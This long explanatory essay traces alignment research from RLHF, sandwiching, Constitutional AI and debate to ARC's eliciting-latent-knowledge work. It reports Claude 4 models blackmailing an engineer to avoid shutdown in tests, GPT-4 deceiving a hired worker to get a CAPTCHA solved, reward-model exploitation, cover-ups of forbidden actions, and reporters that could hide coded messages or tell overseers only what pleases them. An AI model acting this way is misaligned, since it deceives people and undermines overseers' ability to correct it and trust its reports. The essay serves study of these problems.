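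The Reflection team had trained its labelers closely, but Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and relied on lots of varied data. As a result, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the Reddit project. The crowdworkers also did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

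The paper's best-known result is that RLHF imposed an alignment tax on small models but not on large ones. Small models got worse at a wide range of standard tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on the tests when they were given no examples, and as well as before when they were given some. Models specialized in code got better at programming. Unlike the InstructGPT team, Bai and colleagues didn't need to mix in any of the model's original training data.

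They noted that anyone who studied only small models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones. This is good evidence for Anthropic's view that safety researchers need large models, but not that they need the largest ones, since the alignment tax had already disappeared in a model less than a tenth the size of GPT-3.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some early assistants gave the same overcautious answer to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn. A model can get a nearly perfect harmlessness score just by learning when to say "I can't answer that."

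The way they collected the data made this worse. In the harm task, the crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations deteriorated and the model never saw a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. As a partial fix, they trained on more of the helpfulness prompts. Larger reward models also handled the mixture better.

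They also looked for the failure that Stiennon and colleagues had found, in which a model learns to score well on the reward model instead of producing what people prefer. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against the first reward model and scored it with the second one too. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were too high. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test needs no new human judgments, but it can't detect an error that both reward models share, such as scoring responses with broken links too highly.

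For much of the training, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model has drifted from its starting point. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required four times as much divergence. Bai and colleagues speculated that in this range RLHF may mostly steer a model toward answers it could already give, without teaching it new skills.

To keep the reward model from scoring replies too highly, they spent about five weeks collecting crowdworkers' comparisons of replies from their latest assistant, and retrained both the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred an assistant trained partly on these newer comparisons. But the method works only as long as people can tell which reply is better, and better replies were harder to tell apart. The reward model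 predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the oldest data and only 67% on the newest.

In one example, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply says the assistant doesn't know and suggests Google. The other gives a long, confident explanation but says there are 270 electors, when there are 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. The researchers had written both replies themselves, so the pair was unlike anything in the training data, but as in the Reflection team's physicist example, a tidy wrong answer was rewarded more than an honest one.

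### People with an unreliable assistant

Anthropic's first direct test of scalable oversight was *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which Samuel Bowman led. It dealt with the difficulty of testing oversight methods meant for systems that know more than their supervisors. If nobody knows the right answers, there is no way to tell whether the supervision worked.

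Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had suggested the solution, known as *sandwiching*, the year before. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so the model is sandwiched between them. The ordinary people try to get good answers with the model's help but without the experts'. The researchers then mark the results against the experts' answers. If a method brings ordinary people up to expert level, it might also work on tasks where there are no experts to ask.

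The participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from exams in specialist subjects and some about stories too long to read in the time they had. Their only help was a chat assistant that often made mistakes. The instructions suggested ways to deal with these mistakes. Participants could ask for a quotation from the story and search the text to check that it was real, ask for the best arguments for and against each answer, or tell the assistant to criticize what it had just said.

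The instructions also warned that the assistant strongly tended to avoid contradicting itself, so after making a mistake it would often change later answers to match. Participants could press a button to clear its memory and ask again. Barnes and colleagues had introduced cross-examination in their debates for a similar reason.

People working with the assistant did substantially better than either people or the assistant alone, but still worse than the experts. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad, they might have done no better than the assistant. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the experiment a first proof of concept for the sandwiching design, which seems about right. The assistant was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to get these particular people to accept wrong answers. The Reddit project had shown how much difference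 that kind of training can make.

### A model that follows written principles

In the sandwiching experiment, a person still made every decision. A month later, *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a way to train an assistant to be harmless without human judgments about which replies were harmful. The researchers replaced those judgments with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

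They started with a model that they had trained by RLHF to be helpful and nothing else, so it would help with almost anything. The first stage then went like this:

1. The model answers a harmful request. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticize its own answer in light of it. The model points out that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy.
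3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer to deal with the criticism. It now advises against the hacking.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles, then train a model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces the crowdworkers in comparing answers for harm. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model takes the request, both answers and one of the principles, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one. The researchers combined these estimates with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model to train the assistant as before.

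Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections instead of just refusing, so it came closer to the hostage negotiator that Bai and colleagues had wanted.

*Core views on AI safety* says that such methods are meant to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision. Amplification had the same purpose, and in both methods a model produces the signal that trains the next model. But amplification gets its extra power from splitting questions up, which lets a person and copies of the model reach a better answer together than either could alone. In Constitutional AI, the judging model instead reads the whole request and both answers at once, and it can't detect a flaw that is beyond its understanding.

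So the method saves people work but doesn't help them judge things they couldn't judge before. It suits harmlessness well, because most people can tell when an answer helps with hacking, and the only difficulty is reading tens of thousands of such answers. In OpenAI's critiques project that same year, a person read the model's criticisms, whereas in Constitutional AI they go back to the model and nobody has to read them. But the method has no tree of subquestions in which mistakes can add up, and a general-purpose assistant can use it on any request without anyone first working out how to divide the task.

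### Debates about stories

In March 2023 Anthropic listed debate between AIs among the methods it was researching. Bowman was also involved in the two studies that best show what came of this research. Both again used long stories, which the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, which software checked against the text. This set-up is much like the 2018 game with handwritten digits.

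In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used human debaters. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This is consistent with the 2018 claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, since otherwise greater persuasiveness should have helped the liar just as much.

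These results are much better than those the Reflection team got from its physics puzzles, but the task is also easier for the honest debater. A single quotation can settle many questions about a story, and a debater can search the whole text for it. A story of a few thousand words leaves little room for the long, obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano could not overcome.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

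By 2025 Anthropic had a new problem with its own models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that nothing in the training had encouraged this, and that it came from a gap in what the training covered. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats, while in the tests the model was acting on its own, reading email and using software tools. Irving's chatbot Sparrow, which wrote racist poems, had the same kind of gap.

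The researchers thought that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had read before its safety training, including a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then made similar transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, even though the assistant did the right thing in both sets.

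The most effective training data resembled the tests least. In it, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer without having to act. This data used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests, yet it worked as well and did better on a broader audit. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the tests. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had the training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, because Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero.

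The advice data drew heavily on the 2022 method. Claude wrote a first answer, reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, and then rewrote the answer to fit. By then the constitution was a long statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. The rewriting mattered far more than any other step. When the researchers left it out, bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

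In a different approach, the team trained the model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behave well, few of which involved blackmail. In one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results partly support both sides of the argument between Amodei and Irving. Good behaviour in chat didn't carry over by itself to acting, even in models far more capable than Sparrow. But once the researchers trained on reasons as well as actions, it did carry over, even to situations quite different from those in training. Kutasov and colleagues, who included Leike, Askell and Olah, caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations, that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other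 training rewarded cheating.

Evan Hubinger, who also co-wrote the paper, had taken a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, was also less encouraging about the present. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that the right data can improve behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. But it suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* are not yet typical.

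Lindsey's team used to aim for a complete understanding of how networks work. Over the past year it has moved toward problems it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months, such as working out why a model misbehaved. It has had many cases to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Amplification, debate and Constitutional AI all oversee a model by having people or models judge what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor what happens inside the model directly.

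### Handing the research to Claude

Anthropic has also started on the last step of Leike's old plan at OpenAI, having AI do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an early experiment in which Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak one's supervision. Leike's Superalignment team had worked on this problem in 2023.

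The newer experiment is more practical. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again. For all ten, the best methods made the behaviour significantly less common and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help.

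Anthropic cautioned that such tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it hadn't checked whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had also picked problems for which a good test already existed, so that the agents' success didn't depend on a person's judgment. They wrote that this isn't possible in some alignment research, such as scalable oversight and eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem Christiano had left OpenAI to work on.

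## How did Paul Christiano get from amplification to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

Besides the obfuscated arguments problem, Christiano already had another reason to doubt that amplification and debate would be enough. In 2020, while still at OpenAI, he argued that a model may learn facts in training that no series of subquestions could bring out. By the end of 2021 this worry had become ARC's main research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

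### Facts that nobody can check

Christiano called information *accessible* if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly, and he called all other information *inaccessible*. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say, because they can wait and hear whether it was right. To predict well, the model may have to work out what Alice is thinking. But developers can't train it the same way to report her thoughts, because they have no correct answers to compare its reports with. They can also check whether an argument is convincing, but perhaps not whether it is correct.

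Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical civilization that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. It trains a network on a few hundred days of astronomical observations, and the network then accurately predicts the planets' positions. The network has presumably learned something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its millions of weights. So people also ask it for an explanation, and reward explanations that are short and sound plausible. Because they don't know the law themselves, they end up rewarding whatever sounds right, like the layperson paying the physicist.

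A reader objected that the network might not have discovered gravity, since people could predict the positions of stars long before Newton. The objection is fair and applies to everything that follows, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

Christiano's main fear was a model that treats every question as a question about which answer would most please the person training it. He called this the *instrumental policy*. Such a model gives true answers when people can check them and believable ones when they can't, so it scores at least as well as an honest model. It may also be easier to learn, because it only has to reinterpret questions in this way, while an honest model needs extra machinery to put its knowledge into words.

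Christiano expected people who relied on accessible facts alone to lose out to AI systems that used inaccessible information for their own goals. He compared this to running a company entirely by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on a result that is easy to measure. The company would do well on whatever it measured, but its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill. Rivals that could take everything into account would beat it.

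Amplification and debate don't solve this, because both rely on splitting questions up. In December 2021 Christiano illustrated the difficulty to Filan with the question of how tall the Eiffel Tower is. That question doesn't break down into simpler ones, and somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns huge numbers of such facts through *gradient descent*, which gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. In principle, an enormous team of people could read all the same training data and draw their own conclusions. But amplification needs subquestions that the trained model can answer itself, and a model that has learned the tower's height hasn't necessarily learned how to find it out.

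Christiano was less worried about facts that are easy to look up, such as the height of a tower, than about knowledge that resembles an expert's intuition, such as a sense that some piece of code will be hard to maintain. There may be no argument behind that intuition to examine, so even a debate protocol that could deal with obfuscated arguments wouldn't help.

Christiano still thought amplification was by far the best concrete method to scale up, though probably not a complete solution. Flint, more radically, thought AI might need less of machine learning's search for networks that score well on some test, and more design from first principles, of the kind engineers use for aeroplanes and toothbrushes. Christiano answered that search was far outperforming design in AI. He saw his job as "preparing for the worst" in case AI turned out to involve dangerous search.

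### A manual for people to use

Christiano's proposed fix, which became known as *imitative generalization*, was to train something like a reference manual that people would use to answer questions themselves, instead of a network that held the knowledge internally. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought that neural networks start with the wrong *prior*, meaning the wrong weighting of how plausible different explanations are before any evidence comes in. Having people judge the manual would replace the network's prior with a human one.

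Barnes explained the idea with photographs of dogs. Suppose that in the labelled photos every husky happens to be standing on snow, but in the new photos some are on grass. A network may learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and it will then get the new photos wrong. In imitative generalization, the computer instead searches for a set of written instructions, z, with the highest score:

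score(z) = log P(z) + the sum, over all labelled photos, of log P(label | photo, z)

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the instructions. The second measures how likely the person thinks the correct labels are, given the photos and the instructions. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" predict the old labels equally well, so they score the same on the second term. If a person finds the first description a hundred times more plausible, its total score is higher by log 100, or about 4.6 points.

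No person could read every candidate manual, so one model learns to predict how plausible a person would find a manual, and another learns to predict how a person using it would label each photo. Both models imitate human judgments only on the kinds of cases they were trained on, so neither has to extrapolate to cases that people couldn't judge.

But the manual has to contain everything a network could have learned, and Christiano told Filan that the plan was hopeless if the manual had to be text. A network with a billion weights can represent a simulation that takes a billion numbers to describe, and searching for a written manual of that size would be far harder than training the network. Skills are also hard to put into words. An image classifier may have learned that a particular kind of curve often belongs to a book, which takes many more words to say than weights to store. Barnes suggested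 giving people a network with notes on what its parts do, but it wasn't clear what notes would let them understand it well enough.

A worse problem was that someone with a perfect simulation of the world's atoms could say where every atom was but not where the people were.

### Looking for stories of failure

In March 2021, after leaving OpenAI and before announcing ARC, Christiano described his planned research method. He wanted a training algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in an AI that deliberately deceived people and resisted correction. The algorithm also had to be competitive, giving nearly the same abilities for nearly the same cost as training without it, because developers might otherwise use something more dangerous. Under this worst-case method, he would propose an algorithm, look for a story in which it failed, and reject the algorithm if he found one.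 Even an unlikely story counted if it was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

Christiano tested imitative generalization by imagining a model that simulates the world atom by atom. The simulation includes the computer that stores the training videos, so the model can predict the videos by reading them off the simulated computer. People could make the same predictions with a manual that described all the atoms. Adding a chapter on which atoms make up a person would make the manual longer, and therefore less plausible, without improving its predictions. A search for a plausible manual that predicts well would leave that chapter out, so people could not use the manual to find out whether anyone was alive.

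Christiano then noticed that this story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. But a model could instead use concepts that were coarser than atoms and still unfamiliar to people, and the same thing would go wrong. He concluded that the failure could probably happen, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

He argued for starting with theory mostly because it was faster. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and many failures show up in simple imaginary cases. If he could find no way for an algorithm to fail, it would also have a good chance of working on future systems, even if nobody could predict what those would be like. If every algorithm failed, he expected to learn something about why, as computer scientists often do when they can't solve a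 problem.

Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. He thought it about 50% likely that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to pursue theory and empirical work at the same time. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected the practical work to outweigh it by orders of magnitude.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was among the three people Christiano thanked for comments on a draft. So two months before Anthropic became public, a founder of the supposedly experimental branch was helping the founder of the theoretical one explain his method.

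The method changed Christiano's daily work. He told Filan that he had mostly written code until about a year earlier, and now he stared at whiteboards. A typical story began with a few lines of pseudocode for what a network might have learned. He then imagined a simple world in which that program did well in training, and looked for a training objective that would have produced something better.

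### The diamond in the vault

ARC published its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. Christiano wrote it with Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. They asked how to get a model to report what it knows about events that people can't see, but didn't claim a solution. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described its main contribution as a list of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seemed hard.

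Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and moving parts. People can't operate it well themselves, so an AI does. The core of the AI is the *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which of the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video.

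Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the video will still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without taking the picture into account, so in some sense it contains the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the owners would have to keep adding more as their own security system became able to fool the existing ones.

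Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part to the model, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. The table shows two reporters that would do equally well in this training.

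| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber hides the theft behind a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The direct translator gives the answer the predictor has worked out. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters are right and so get the same score. If people label any cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

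To make the comparison precise, Christiano and colleagues supposed that people and the predictor both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of facts, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which influence which. A person's net might have one node for the diamond's location. The predictor's might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and fills in the person's node with its location. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then reasons about them as a person would.

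They acknowledged that real networks are much messier than this. But they thought real networks would do some reasoning of this kind, and that it would be odd for a good training method to fail just because the predictor was simple.

Christiano and his colleagues also didn't require the reporter to explain ideas that people lack or settle borderline cases. Suppose somebody replaces a chair with an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06. The reporter needn't explain how, but it mustn't answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The researchers thought honest answers to such plain questions might be enough for safety, since people who could tell that they were really safe and free to grow wiser could leave the harder questions to their future selves.

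### Builder against breaker

ARC examined possible solutions through a game in which a *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter and a *breaker* describes a possible world where that training would produce a bad reporter. To win, the breaker has to show that the model would give a clearly wrong answer to a question it understood, even though it knew the right answer.

In one round, the builder proposes using better-informed labelers. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching, then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

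The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator. But the AI may later find an attack that uses physics no person understands to corrupt the computer's memory, and the reporter will miss it.

So the builder gives people AI assistants to extend their understanding, trained by amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues assumed that this training would work, and that the assistants would do science and describe the results as honestly as they could. The breaker answers that doing science may be a less efficient way to learn than gradient descent. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does.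 A competitive method can use only a little more computing power than ordinary training. The assistants may therefore use up their computing power before they discover everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulates a person with these assistants would miss the rest.

Finally, the builder turns to imitative generalization. If people can learn faster with gradient descent than through science, they can use it to find the best Bayes net for them to use. The operator would then understand the attack and could label it correctly. But the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues compared this to being handed the code by aliens who are simulating our universe. We could predict everything on the video and still not know which part of the code was the diamond. People would have to match the new net to their own concepts, which was the reporter's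 original job. ARC calls this problem *ontology identification*.

The three rounds led Christiano and colleagues to the report's most important claim about the old research programme, that amplification, debate and imitative generalization wouldn't solve ELK even if they overcame every other objection. They believed this because all three methods improve human judgment, and a reporter can learn to simulate the improved judgment too.

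This claim is about the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues still saw some use in the older methods. If a powerful AI had arrived with little warning, they would have used amplification and debate as far as possible. They would also have trained many different reporters and taken it seriously if even one reported tampering, because a faulty reporter is more likely to miss what a person would miss than to raise a false alarm.

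### Penalizing the wrong reporter

If two reporters give the same answers in training, something other than those answers must determine which one training produces. A *regularizer* does this by adding a penalty to the score, such as one for complexity. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be larger for the human simulator.

Penalizing complexity looked promising, because the human simulator has to contain everything people believe about the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and the human picture of the world stays the same size. If the predictor reasons about physical fields, the entry for "person" has to go from fields to atoms to molecules and so on. With enough layers, simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

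Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness. The direct translator can save time by reusing what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's network has ten trillion nodes and the answer depends on a large share of them, looking up those nodes may take longer than simulating a person. ARC did not rule out that someone could design questions hard enough to slow the human simulator down.

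A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. If a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the predictor represents the theft before it computes what the camera will eventually show. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator needs the rest of the video, so a penalty for later answers would favour the direct translator.

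In the counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Just after the tampering, the predictor's calculations don't yet show whether there will be a theft, but they already show that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as the calculations show what people will believe is now faster than an honest one.

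They also tried using the fact that a direct translator would work with only one predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language. It might check whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, and the training could penalize it for that. But it could avoid the penalty by memorizing what the real predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. This takes little memory if the predictor is easy to describe, as a huge simulation governed by a few physical laws would be.

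The last main proposal compares a reporter's answers across different situations. Two break-ins might be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious. However, a bad reporter could learn to give consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues thought it could probably do so with little computation in some possible world, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

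By then they were no longer sure that ELK had a fundamental obstacle. They had first thought the hard part was finding any score that favored the direct translator, but several of their penalties now did so in the simplest cases. Their favorite approach, also one of the vaguest, was to look at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. If a diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it will probably still be there after 11. An honest reporter's answers about those two times might agree because of a strong connection between two neurons in the predictor, while a human simulator's would agree because it had looked for a story that people would find consistent. Nobody knew how to define such a reason precisely enough to train on it.

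Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He and his colleagues thought that solving ELK could make powerful AI much easier to align.

### The prize

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all known counterexamples. An entry could win even if ARC then found a new counterexample to it. ARC warned that better data probably wouldn't be enough, and that entrants would have to penalize something about the model's inner structure as well as its answers.

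The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had reserved for an especially promising new idea.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator discards most of what the predictor knows, so its answers should be less useful. But a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its answers. For example, it could answer questions about the far side of the moon, which the camera never shows, in whatever way passed information to the other AI.

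Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might make ten attempts to steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but not the tenth, although the tenth is almost the same as the ninth. It is hard to define "almost the same" in terms of the predictor's internal state, because a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could represent a very different world by adding only the word "not".

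A third group, which included Barnes and Nate Thomas, suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation was the easiest way to answer. At each later step, updating an honest reporter would be easier than replacing it with a dishonest one. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained early to be honest will stay honest. Amodei had said something similar to Irving about good behaviour in general. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, entirely new way of predicting the world. The reporter then has to learn a new translation, and if that translation is complicated enough, simulating a person will again be easier than translating honestly.

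ARC was surprised by how many proposals it received and how good they were, but none of them solved the problem. It had already considered most of the approaches, and it had underestimated how often people would arrive at the same ideas.

### Are the worst cases worth solving?

One critic of the builder–breaker game complained that it makes researchers assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds, or to value pleasing whoever gives the reward. The breaker only has to point out the second possibility for the builder to abandon ordinary training and invent something elaborate. But which value the AI learns may depend on training details that researchers could study now.

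A defender of the game answered that the builder is free to run the experiment and report the result. The critic accepted this and agreed that the complaint was really about how people tend to play. The two still disagreed about how much experiments on today's models could show about far more capable ones.

Christiano and colleagues had given their own reasons for using worst cases. They feared a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model. Even if no strategy survived, experimenters could learn from the counterexamples what to watch for. In March, Christiano had added that he didn't know of any alignment method that works *because* a network is messy, so a method that fails on a simple imaginary network probably can't be trusted on a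 real one.

That is a good defence of simple cases but a weaker defence of extreme ones. Several of the counterexamples need a predictor so large that translating its concepts takes more work than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the version with layers of physics wasn't very realistic and couldn't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. A method that failed only in such extreme cases might be good enough in practice.

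Christiano told Filan it was fairly plausible that existing methods would be enough, if a competent team that cared about alignment applied them well. By his account, the more optimistic researchers at AI companies expected AI systems to reason in ways that people could mostly follow, whereas he was often thinking about systems that reasoned in very alien ways. Many of them also expected his search for an algorithm to continue for years without making progress. So did people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff were much more pessimistic than he was about aligning anything like current AI. He thought he would know by the end of 2022 whether the theoretical work was making progress, and said he could wind it down if it wasn't.

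## What has the Alignment Research Center done since 2021, and has the problem been solved?

When ARC published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021, Christiano gave a one in four chance of major progress within a year, but that progress didn't come. A year later, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the problem into three steps: define what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, find such explanations, and use them to check whether the model is behaving well for its usual reasons. ARC expected significant progress on two of the three within six months.

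The event given a one in four chance didn't happen, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, and the idea ARC has worked on ever since does date from 2022. But the six-month forecast was too hopeful. In 2026 ARC still had no complete definition of the explanations it wants and no precise version of the third step.

ARC's best-known work from this period had little to do with ELK. Barnes's group, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things on their own. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group checked whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself and avoid being shut down, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. In one test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. ARC Evals became METR at the end of 2023. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025),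 METR researchers measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the theory and evaluation groups did completely separate work and had shared an organisation only for convenience.

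### Arguments that fall short of proof

The ELK report had left open what counts as the reason for a reporter's answers. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a definition in how mathematicians reason when they can't prove something. Mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection.

For example, near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If the primality of a number and of the number two above it were independent, both would be prime about one time in 430. But if the first number is odd, so is the second, which doubles the estimate. One of any three consecutive odd numbers is divisible by 3, and allowing for that lowers the estimate by a quarter. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about one in 325. This is not a proof, but actual counts of primes agree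 with the estimate.

Each correction is a small *heuristic argument*, which accounts for a connection that the earlier estimate left out. ARC wanted an algorithm that could take any calculation and any set of such arguments, and return its best estimate of the result. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument may be overturned by a later one, but it can be much shorter. This matters for neural networks, which are enormous calculations that nobody expects to prove much about.

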